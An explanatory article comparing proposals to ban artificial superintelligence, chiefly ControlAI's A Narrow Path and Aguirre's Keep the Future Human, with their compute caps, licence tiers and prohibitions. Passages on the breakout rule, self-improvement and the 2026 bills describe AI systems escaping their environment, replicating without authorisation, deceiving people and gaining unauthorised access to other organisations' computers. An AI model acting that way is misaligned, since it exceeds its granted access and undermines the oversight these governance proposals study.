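# Proposals to ban superintelligence outright: A Narrow Path, Keep the Future Human and the bills that followed

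## What these proposals would ban, and how the idea developed

Proposals to ban superintelligence would make it illegal for anyone, including companies, universities and armies, to build artificial intelligence that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such plans since 2023. Two of the fullest are *A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to the US Congress with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

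### Prohibited and licensable systems

Governments usually license dangerous technology, with a regulator examining the applicant's evidence and granting permission if it is good enough. Many plans for governing AI would similarly require developers to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *Taking control*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI (2023) uses nuclear power as a model. Miotti writes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission caps the added cancer risk for people living near a reactor at 0.1%, and that anyone who wants to build a reactor must show it stays under that limit. AI systems that a regulator can approve on such evidence make up a licensable tier.

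A ban adds a prohibited tier above the licensable one. Suppose a developer applies to build a superintelligence, independent auditors have confirmed every claim in its safety file, and no test has found a fault. The regulator would approve the application in the licensable tier but refuse it without review in the prohibited tier, because no licence, safety case or audit can make the system lawful while the ban stands. Some arms control already works this way. A government can't get permission to stockpile nerve gas for war by proving that its warehouses are secure.

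In practice the tiers can be hard to tell apart. Aguirre wants numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before development begins on the most capable systems he would still license. Miotti lists evidence a developer might offer, such as a convincing case that a system cannot deceive people of its own accord, but concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmatively that a system is safe. A licence whose conditions nobody can meet stops development just as a ban does. If a company did meet the conditions, a licence would let it go ahead, while a ban would make it wait until governments lifted the prohibition for the whole class of systems, a decision that may depend on more than the company's evidence.

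Advocates think licensing is too weak for the top tier. They argue that nobody could understand or correct a superintelligence well enough to vouch for it, and that one mistaken approval could be irreversible. Aguirre compares a person in charge of such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. He acknowledges in a note that the formal results behind the comparison fall short of mathematical proof, and that a general intelligence built by very different methods might have provable safety properties. If that is possible, his argument supports a long ban better than a permanent one.

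### The terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level across most of them. Aguirre finds "human level" too loose, because people's abilities vary enormously and machines already far exceed them at some tasks while trailing at others. He defines "full" AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (it acts without oversight), high generality (it works across many fields) and high intelligence (it performs at or above the level of top experts). A Go program that beats every human player is intelligent enough to meet this definition but isn't full AGI, because it lacks generality.

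In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In that usage, the term covers even simple AI such as spam filters. The proposals to ban superintelligence use the word in its older, much narrower sense.

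Training produces a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and its speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. Aguirre estimates that training models such as the GPT series, Claude and Gemini takes about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, matching that would take around a billion years, he reckons. His very rough estimate for running such a model at the speed a person handles text is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

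A compute cap is a legal maximum on either quantity. Drafters use different units for these caps. The 2023 treaty draft described below counts 32-bit operations, while Aguirre counts 16-bit operations, which are less precise and which AI chips generally perform faster. The same figure in two proposals may therefore represent different amounts of work.

A precursor is a technology, resource or capability, such as a large data centre, that would be needed to build superintelligence but also has other uses. Because of those other uses, drafters tend to treat precursors less strictly than superintelligence itself. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, for example, would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain but "monitor and restrict" its precursors.

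### What could trigger a ban

The proposals use three criteria to determine whether a ban applies to an AI system: what it can do, how much compute went into it, and how its makers developed it.

A capability trigger bans dangerous abilities directly. Sanders and Casar, for instance, would prohibit any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its size or purpose. But developers learn most of what a system can do by testing it after they have built it. Aguirre warns that once somebody has built a system at great cost, the pressure to use it will be enormous, and so will the temptation to leak or steal it.

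Compute has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, and an inspector can check the estimate against the chips in the building. But compute measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre himself calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A compute cap will therefore forbid some harmless large models and permit any dangerous small ones.

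A law with a development trigger regulates how an AI is developed. *A Narrow Path* includes the safety condition "No AIs improving AIs", according to starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed the plan. This condition targets self-improving AI, meaning AI that plays a major part in developing more capable AI. If each generation built a better successor, the result would be recursive self-improvement, which many advocates consider the most likely route to superintelligence. Under a development trigger, a model designed by human engineers could be lawful while a model with identical abilities could be unlawful because an earlier model did most of the designing. Casar told reporters that his bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams.

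Most of the proposals combine triggers, so that a system missed by one can still be covered by another. All three differ from a rule about use, which forbids a practice without restricting the technology itself. Aguirre criticises the European Union's AI Act of 2024 on this point. The Act bans some systems as unacceptable, but in his reading it does not ban AGI or superintelligence, or prevent their development.

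### From a treaty draft to bills, 2023–2026

The idea became a legal proposal in the autumn of 2023, when the British government was preparing the first AI Safety Summit. Anthropic had just published a "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grew. In *Taking control*, written for the summit, Miotti objected that under such policies a system is presumed safe until an auditor shows otherwise. He proposed sorting AI development into bands by training compute. Work in the lowest band could continue as before, while work in the middle band would need affirmative evidence of safety. Work in the top band would be banned except at a single, internationally run laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would study how to control such systems.

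A draft treaty followed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Miotti worked on with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. It would set a Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. For a training run between the two, such as one of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer would have to show safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Any run above the Moratorium Threshold would be illegal for military and civilian developers alike, regardless of safeguards. A separate clause would prohibit AGI and superintelligence by name, so a system that reached human level on modest compute would also be illegal.

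The cap covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and was already selling. Aguirre cites an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, some twenty times the Moratorium Threshold. The cap was also meant to tighten, because better algorithms were expected to let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. The draft provides for yearly conferences in Geneva to review the thresholds.

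The treaty would have taken effect once two states ratified it, and any state could have left on six months' notice. A new international agency could have lifted the moratorium on "compelling evidence" that the agency itself could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti hoped most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. No government took up the draft, but specialists have continued to cite it, for example in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

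Aguirre was working on similar ideas. A first version of his essay, which *Taking control* cites as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, was out by November 2023. He rewrote it as *Keep the Future Human*, dated 5 March 2025, which separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. His training cap starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's figure and more than developers had used to train any model when he wrote. His plan therefore left existing models legal, while Miotti's draft would have pushed the industry back to below GPT-4's level.

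ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* between those two versions, in October 2024. The plan aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and much of it deals with capabilities that might lead there. Aguirre endorses it in a footnote but judges that it would take even more political will than his own. ControlAI then turned the plan into a lobbying programme. *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the group's policy briefs for individual countries and draft bills for Britain and the United States.

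The widest public support came with the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, a single sentence that tens of thousands of people signed. The statement, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and stay under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition goes beyond anything in the 2023 treaty draft, because the ban would remain without public support even if every expert accepted a developer's safety file. The statement doesn't specify who would measure either condition, or how. The organisers' own polling found 64% in agreement and 5% for the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but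 a campaign's poll on its own demand is weak evidence of how people would weigh a ban against its costs.

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long worried about extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Legislators acted in September 2026, after AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers that summer. Sanders announced his bill on 3 September (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Five days later, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both the United States and Britain. Sanders and Casar presented their legislation in detail on 23 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils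 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it contains both tiers: advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and superintelligence could not receive it. The American ban would also be permanent, whereas the 2023 treaty draft and the 2025 Statement each set conditions for ending a prohibition.

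## A Narrow Path: a ban on superintelligence and on the capabilities that lead to it

ControlAI's case for a ban starts from two claims in the introduction to *A Narrow Path*: people have no method for controlling an entity more intelligent than themselves, and they can't predict in advance how intelligent an advanced AI will be. If developers could make that prediction, a cautious company could build more capable systems and stop just short of one it couldn't control. Without reliable prediction, it might pass that point during a training run and find out afterwards. The plan would therefore stop developers some way before superintelligence, at capabilities that ControlAI thinks lead to it.

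*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. In its summary of the plan, ControlAI adds that countries should coordinate the response, because it would be dangerous for one country to impose it on the rest. The group does not object to most AI development, which it calls beneficial. It hopes for a future in which people end disease and extreme poverty while staying in control of what they create.

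*A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence is dangerous and contains little evidence for it. When ControlAI posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader checked the factual claims in the introduction and judged about half of them sound. For the claim that people can create an AI to rival humanity, ControlAI had cited a magazine article about an IQ test given to ChatGPT in March 2023. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't support it. The sources were better for the claim that scientists and industry leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will find little in the plan to change their mind, and will probably find its rules far too severe.

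### Four conditions and their penalties

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. The bans belong to Phase 0, which proposes laws and institutions for countries to adopt immediately. Phase 0 sets four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level at general tasks. ControlAI's undated brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a national regulator to enforce the same four conditions.

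The rules would apply to models of every size, including those too small to need a licence. Under the brief, a regulator could respond to a breach by revoking the developer's licences, deleting its AI systems and pursuing it under criminal law. The plan itself lists more penalties. Regulators could stop a single training run or close a whole project, have the team fired and, in extreme cases, dissolve the company and auction its assets. ControlAI wants the officials who hold these powers to be adequately independent of political decision-making.

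### No AIs improving AIs

The plan bars any AI from playing "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". ControlAI fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI recursively improves itself too fast for people to follow, and the rule is meant to keep this process slow enough to supervise. It is also meant to stop a group with few researchers from using a capable model to find ways around the plan's other limits.

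The plan gives examples of what it would allow and what it would forbid. A programmer may use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to correct typos, and an AI may write "trivial functions", small pieces of routine code. A developer may not have a language model train itself by optimising its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Much of the work in an AI laboratory falls between these examples, and critics doubt that a regulator could say where minor help becomes major.

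ControlAI narrowed the rule with the term "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written line by line by engineers. A model such as ChatGPT is a found system because a training program arrives at it by adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI explained that the rule applies only to found systems and exempts any code written by people, even if it is an AI program. A hand-written script that tries a hundred training settings and keeps the best would presumably stay legal, but a language model that ran the same search might not.

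Another participant replied that nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, are found systems, so the rule would still be onerous. ControlAI had said that it covers "a very small subset of all AI activities". Both may be right, depending on what one counts. The rule wouldn't affect most of the world's software, which isn't a trained model, but it would cover almost everything that people now call AI.

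The brief's wording is slightly broader. ControlAI would stop AI systems from building or improving others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". "Particularly" makes trained models the main concern but not the only one. "Not directly written by humans" could also cover a conventional program written by an AI, even though it wasn't found by optimisation. A legislature would have to choose between these versions because they treat AI-written code differently.

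### No AIs that can break out of their environment

ControlAI's brief would forbid any AI system able to escape its environment, meaning the computers, files and networks that its operators have given it to work in. It would also forbid an AI from accessing outside systems or networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator judges the degree or scope of that access unsafe by design.

The words about authorisation mean that the owner's consent is no defence. A shop could lawfully connect a model to its own order records to help it answer customers, unless the regulator objected. But if a thousand companies each gave the same model the administrator passwords to their networks, the regulator could decide that no single AI should have so much access, even though every company had agreed. The brief doesn't list acceptable connections, so what stays legal would depend heavily on the regulator's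 judgement.

The US version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* says that AI systems "must not escape", whereas the country-neutral brief says that they "must not be able to escape". A developer would break the American rule when its model got out, but would break the other by having a model that could get out, even if it never tried. The original plan also refers to AIs *capable* of breaking out, and that wording better fits its preventive purpose, because an escaped system might copy itself onto computers that no regulator can reach. Both briefs would require the regulator to prohibit dangerous capabilities, including "unauthorised replication".

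However, it is harder to establish that a model can escape than that it has escaped. Whether it can depends on the enclosure as well as the model, so a developer could comply by weakening the model or strengthening the enclosure. A failed attempt in testing shows only that the model didn't get out of that enclosure that time. Some current models would already be difficult cases. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an article ControlAI published in April 2026, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour call Anthropic's Claude Mythos "superhuman" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems. A regulator applying the plan's condition would have to work out what enclosure could reliably hold such a model.

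### No unbounded AIs

ControlAI calls an AI unbounded if there is no safety case for it, meaning a robust argument for why the AI won't use its "capabilities of concern". ControlAI would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an unbounded AI. Whether an AI is unbounded therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on the AI itself, so an unchanged model could become legal once somebody worked out the argument.

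This makes the condition unusual in the set. It allows a system that has a safety case, whereas a true prohibited tier would ban the system regardless. The rule therefore works more like a licensing requirement than an absolute ban.

Narrow systems should be the easiest to bound. A chess program can only output a move, which is enough for its developer to show that it cannot help anyone build a weapon. The developer of a general chatbot cannot rely on limited output, because the chatbot's text can include recipes, computer code or advice on chemistry. She would have to show that the model's training, or some outside control, keeps it from using a dangerous skill it may well have. ControlAI wants narrow systems to flourish, and in the American brief it expects specialised AIs to boost the economy, protect soldiers and improve public services.

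How much the rule would forbid depends on how robust an argument has to be. Miotti conceded in 2023 that experts did not know how to give affirmative proof of safety. If regulators demanded such proof, they might have to refuse every general-purpose model on the market. If they accepted a good set of test results, the rule might change little about how companies release models now. The brief requires a safety case for development as well as deployment, which is harder still because there is no model to test before training. The argument would have to rest on a prediction, and ControlAI itself assumes that nobody can reliably predict an advanced AI's intelligence.

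### A limit on general intelligence

The remaining condition is the ban on superintelligence itself. In ControlAI's brief, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This would ban a system that outdid people in law, engineering, medicine and most other fields. Because the limit applies to general tasks, specialised systems would stay legal however good they are, including chess programs that beat every grandmaster and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

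ControlAI's brief doesn't specify whether a superintelligence must outperform an average person, the best expert in each field, or all of humanity working together. Leahy and Alfour come closest to the last of these when they define superintelligence as systems powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity". An AI somewhat better than most professionals might still be legal under their definition but already too capable under the brief's. People disagree about whether a regulator could test for either standard.

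Phase 0 also aims to keep AI from getting near the limit. Regulators can't measure the intelligence of a model that doesn't exist yet, so ControlAI relies on things they can check. The regulator in the brief would supervise models above certain compute thresholds and "general intelligence benchmarks", which are standard tests of ability across many subjects. An AI Safety Board within the regulator would set the thresholds, define the capabilities that matter for licensing, and have the power to order a model or application shut down. Day to day, the regulator would enforce the limit on general intelligence mainly through licences.

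### The licences beneath the bans

*A Narrow Path* requires licences for models above a certain size. ControlAI's brief sets out three kinds of licence with numerical thresholds, which are the same in the British and American versions.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable one |
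| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track hardware and verify who their customers are |
| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Keep any modified model within the safety rules; approval is automatic if its capabilities have not grown significantly |

The training threshold is ten times the level above which Miotti's 2023 treaty draft would have banned every run. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, illegal under that draft, wouldn't even need a training licence under the brief. GPT-4, which the draft would also have outlawed, would need a licence but could get one. The brief sets no compute limit above which training is illegal regardless of safeguards. It uses compute to determine which developers are regulated and the four conditions to define what those developers may not build.

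The threshold for data centres is low by comparison. A data centre running continuously at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could therefore quickly train a model that needs a licence in a single unlicensed data centre, though a developer might try to spread the work over several. By Aguirre's rough estimate of the computation needed to run a leading model, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would support between ten and a hundred copies. The compute licence would therefore cover many businesses that rent out computers and have no plans to train models.

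Those businesses would have to follow know-your-customer rules, like those banks use to check who is opening an account. The plan also asks cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's model. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path* worried that a provider would be slow to use this kill switch because doing so would lose it money. He suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. After rereading the plan, he decided that ControlAI probably intended something similar in the long run, using "hardware-enabled" mechanisms that build such controls into the equipment. The provider's switch would then be a stopgap.

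The application licence covers what happens after training. A developer who makes an approved model much more capable while building a product on it would have to apply to the regulator again. In the American version, ControlAI would also require applicants to declare the purposes and sectors for which they will use the model. This is meant to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval only for one harmless use. The product would still need any approval its own sector requires, so a medical assistant would have to satisfy the health authorities too.

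ControlAI based parts of this regime on promises governments and companies had already made. At the Seoul AI Summit in 2024, leading companies made voluntary safety commitments, and governments promised to identify thresholds at which the risk from AI would be unacceptable. ControlAI would require applicants for a training licence to match the companies' commitments, and it offers its four prohibitions as the thresholds that governments had yet to set. This probably makes the plan easier to present to ministers, but it doesn't mean the governments at Seoul had agreed to anything like these bans.

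To get a training licence, a developer needs a plan for managing risk, which covers what it will do if the system turns out to be dangerous. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. Miotti had already asked for this kind of evidence in 2023. A company with an excellent emergency plan could therefore still fail the rule on unbounded AIs.

ControlAI would build the regulator out of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023 onwards to study advanced models. Its American brief is the most specific, proposing an agency run by a commission with staggered terms and a near-even split between the parties, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fees from the regulated companies could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI argues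 that fees would encourage prompt decisions. They might also make the agency dependent on a handful of AI companies, since so few train models at this scale. ControlAI is flexible about where the agency sits but recommends against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

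### From a licensed model to a forbidden one

For example, an imaginary company called Larkfield trains its first model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It needs no training licence, but the four bans already apply to it. For its next model it wants ten times as much compute, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and rents a data centre that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second. At full speed the run will take about 46 days. The data centre's owner has a compute licence and has checked Larkfield's identity. Larkfield submits its risk management plan, which includes a shutdown procedure, and receives a training licence.

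The company must also produce a safety case. Suppose the regulator accepts the company's argument that the model won't use any dangerous skills, and grants an application licence for a legal research assistant. If a law firm then adapts the assistant to draft tenancy agreements, approval is automatic because the adaptation adds no significant capability.

Larkfield's engineers now start work on a successor to the assistant. They let the assistant correct typos in their code, which is lawful. Then they fall behind schedule and hand over more of the work. The assistant devises a new training method, runs the experiments and picks the best version, while the engineers review its results once a week. It now has a major role in improving an AI, so the self-improvement rule forbids the project. The rule applies despite Larkfield's licences and whatever the successor's size, including below 10²⁵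 FLOP. The regulator can stop the training run, revoke the licences, delete the successor and prosecute. To do any of this, it has to know how the engineers divided the work with the assistant, which it could not learn from a FLOP count.

If the engineers had done the research themselves, one of the other conditions might still have prohibited the successor. If it could get out of its test environment, it would violate the breakout rule. If Larkfield couldn't explain why the model wouldn't use some dangerous skill, the model would be unbounded until the company found a convincing argument. And if the successor surpassed people across general tasks, it would be prohibited whatever Larkfield argued. But Larkfield would probably discover this only by testing the finished model, and by then the superintelligence would already exist. The self-improvement rule and the demand for a safety case before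 development can both stop a project earlier, which is the main reason to have them alongside the limit on intelligence.

### When the ban could end

*A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for at least twenty years. ControlAI's summary of the plan gives no expiry date for the ban, and Phase 1 would keep it in place. That phase would create international institutions to prevent the controls from collapsing through rivalry between states or secret development by a government or private group. It would also allow some advanced research to continue through a joint international project called GUARD. One LessWrong reader compared the arrangement to a Manhattan Project combined with a ban on competitors.

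The ban could end only through Phase 2, which begins once the danger of a rogue superintelligence has passed and the international system is stable. Researchers would then develop a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design. The science might let developers predict what a system will be able to do, and safe design might let them control it. ControlAI's case starts from the lack of these two abilities. Miotti appears to consider the science quite important, since the discussion of it lasts more than twenty minutes in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the plan.

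The terms for lifting the ban are vaguer than those in Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, which at least named an agency to make the decision. ControlAI's summary of Phase 2 doesn't specify who would judge the new science, or by what test. Its stated goal is "transformative AI under human control", which might well fall short of superintelligence, so a government could complete all three phases and still keep the ban in place.

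### Superintelligence and its precursors

Under Phase 0, countries would act at once, but a country that does so may fear that its rivals won't. Leahy and Alfour addressed this fear in April 2026 by separating superintelligence from its precursors, which they define as all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing it. Their article focuses on two precursors, computing power and the AI systems already in circulation.

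A Narrow Path argues that any country can sensibly ban superintelligence alone. It says a superintelligence would be uncontrollable and could stage a coup, so it would threaten the government that built it as much as anyone else. A country that renounces it would therefore give up nothing it could safely use. This argument depends on ControlAI's premise that superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expected to control one would see banning it alone as a serious sacrifice.

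Precursors, unlike superintelligence, are already useful. Leahy and Alfour cite AI in the war between Russia and Ukraine and in the conflict between the United States and Iran, breakthroughs in biology that followed AlphaFold, and the use of AI for most software development tasks. A country that banned precursors by itself would weaken its army and its economy while others carried on, so they oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. They propose international agreements that take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined. For example, if a treaty limiting data centres required ratification by the United States, China and ten other states, the first country to ratify could keep building until all twelve had ratified, and would never be bound if the others stayed out.

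This is hard to reconcile with the earlier documents. A single country that adopted Phase 0 would restrict precursors immediately, since it would license large data centres and forbid AI systems to do AI research. Taken literally, Leahy and Alfour's definition covers both the data centres and the use of AI for AI research. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), sent to the US government, still presented the plan as the group's "comprehensive policy proposal". Leahy and Alfour recommend international agreements for regulating and monitoring precursors as well as for prohibiting them, so the difference is hard to explain by supposing that each country would license precursors on its own and ban them only jointly with others.

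The difference affects how much a single country could achieve. A state that followed the 2024 plan would stop companies like Larkfield when their models began to do the research. A state that banned only superintelligence, and waited for a treaty before restricting anything else, would let the same companies continue until one of them built it. ControlAI itself assumes that nobody can reliably predict when that will happen.

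## Keep the Future Human: a hard compute cap above four lower risk tiers

ControlAI would forbid several dangerous capabilities, whereas Aguirre would ban all AI above a set amount of computation. Below that limit, governments could license AI under rules that get stricter as a system gains certain properties. The compute limit was in his plan from the beginning. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Aguirre uses "closing the gates" to mean stopping AI development short of systems that outdo people across most intellectual work.

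### Where the danger lies

Aguirre worries most about systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. When he wrote the 2025 essay, he thought only humans combined all three. A machine that did so could run a company or do original research without supervision, so it could replace a person entirely. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he predicts that such machines would concentrate power in the company or government that controlled them, or in the machines themselves if nobody controlled them.

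A system that lacks at least one of the properties is easier to keep as a tool. Aguirre's least worrying examples have only one: a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do nothing else, a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he expects them to take major effort to manage. He calls controllable systems of all these kinds Tool AI, though they can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is.

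Keep the Future Human argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" if AI development stopped at tools. Many of the most capable systems are narrow and need modest computing power; by its figures, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. General models also have unused potential. The paper quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth if they were refined but never enlarged. Medical researchers could use such tools to work faster without handing their research over to a machine.

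Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback. He still favours waiting, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits of AGI later if somebody finds a safe way to build it, while a disaster might be permanent. People who die of a disease in the meantime would miss those benefits. How much their deaths count against the plan depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is and how much faster AGI would find cures than researchers with good tools.

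Aguirre's argument also requires the three properties to be separable, but he concedes in a note that they tend to rise together. It may be particularly hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a short program can turn a chatbot that only answers questions into an agent by feeding its answers into a web browser and returning the results. Aguirre suggests training systems that plan poorly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He also likes the idea of assembling a capable system from simpler parts, none of them close to AGI, that exchange information in a form people can follow.

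### The tiers and their requirements

In its *Appendixes*, Keep the Future Human uses this argument to define five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. A developer has to meet one set of requirements to train a system and another to deploy it.

| Tier | Systems covered | To train | To deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case approved by national authorities |
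| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below authorised levels, plus independent audits; needs approval wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | AGI, strong in all three | National authority must first approve a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below authorised levels, plus required specifications |
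| RT-4 | "Any model that also exceeds" 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Keep the Future Human defines "strong" separately for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A strongly autonomous system can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition covers a chatbot with a browser. A strongly general system has a wide scope, performs tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks.

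AlphaFold belongs in RT-1 because it is strongly intelligent but not general, and it only outputs predictions. GPT-4 also belongs there because Aguirre classes it as general but neither strongly autonomous nor strongly intelligent. Under the tiers, OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 without anyone's permission.

An autonomous vehicle's tier depends on how well it drives. Aguirre classes these vehicles as strongly autonomous but not general, so a car that drives worse than an expert is in RT-1. A car that drives as well as an expert is strong in two properties and moves up to RT-2, so making the car safer would subject its maker to registration and audits. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is also in RT-2 because it is both general and expert.

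Adding tools to a system can change its tier without retraining. Aguirre lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as strongly intelligent. He also suggests that o3 with added tools may already perform most tasks at expert level in mathematics, programming and some sciences. If those tools also let it act alone on long tasks, the combination comes close to RT-3. A regulator would therefore have to assess the tools along with the model, and reassess them as customers add more.

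The properties don't capture every danger. In a note to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre gives the example of an expert virology AI, which might be narrow and passive and so fall into RT-1. He thinks it should probably go in a higher tier, although the table has no rule for moving it. He would not exempt models that anyone can download, and he wants risk assessors to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

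Keep the Future Human also proposes strict liability for harm caused by systems strong in all three properties. This would cover everyone responsible for such a system, and executives would be personally liable in cases of gross negligence. There would be exceptions for systems that are small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe.

### Crossing from RT-3 to RT-4

Suppose a company plans to train an autonomous, general, expert-level system with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which places the system in RT-3. The company must send its national authority a safety and security plan and get approval before training begins. Before release, the company must supply a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm. The model must also meet specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use, and have a kill switch that nobody can remove.

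The guarantee Aguirre requires is a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the number, as engineers provide for other equipment on which lives depend. He hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that a program has properties such as obeying a shutdown command, but so far they can do this only for short programs and simple properties.

If the company instead plans to use 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the plan falls in RT-4. The company's national authority can't approve it, and no state can lift the cap alone. A deployed RT-3 system could also move into RT-4 without further training if its owner connected enough chips to run it faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

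In his chapter on regulation, Aguirre wants the numerical guarantees before development, but the table requires only an approved plan at that stage and leaves the guarantee until deployment. A company following the table could therefore build an AGI, fail to make the safety case, and be left with an expensive system it is not allowed to release and all the temptations Aguirre warns about. Requiring the guarantees before development avoids this but has the same difficulty as ControlAI's demand for a safety case before training.

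### Narrow models above the cap, and AGI below it

The phrase "any model that also exceeds" leaves it unclear whether RT-4 covers narrow models. "Any model" suggests that it does, but "also" could mean that a model must qualify for RT-3 as well as exceed a limit. A successor to AlphaFold that took 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and only predicted the behaviour of proteins would be illegal under the first reading but stay in RT-1 with AlphaFold under the second.

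The rest of *Keep the Future Human* favours a ban on both kinds of model. Aguirre asks governments to limit the "total compute going into any AI model output" and mentions no exception for narrow systems. He also wants prohibitions to be as unambiguous as possible. If the cap applied only to AGI, an inspector who found an oversized training run would have to decide whether the model would be autonomous, general and intelligent, and the developer would have a strong incentive to call it narrow. The cap would have restricted little harmless science when Aguirre wrote, since by his figures AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-millionth of the cap. A legislature could settle the question by deleting "also" or by writing an explicit exemption, though an exemption would lead to disputes over who qualifies.

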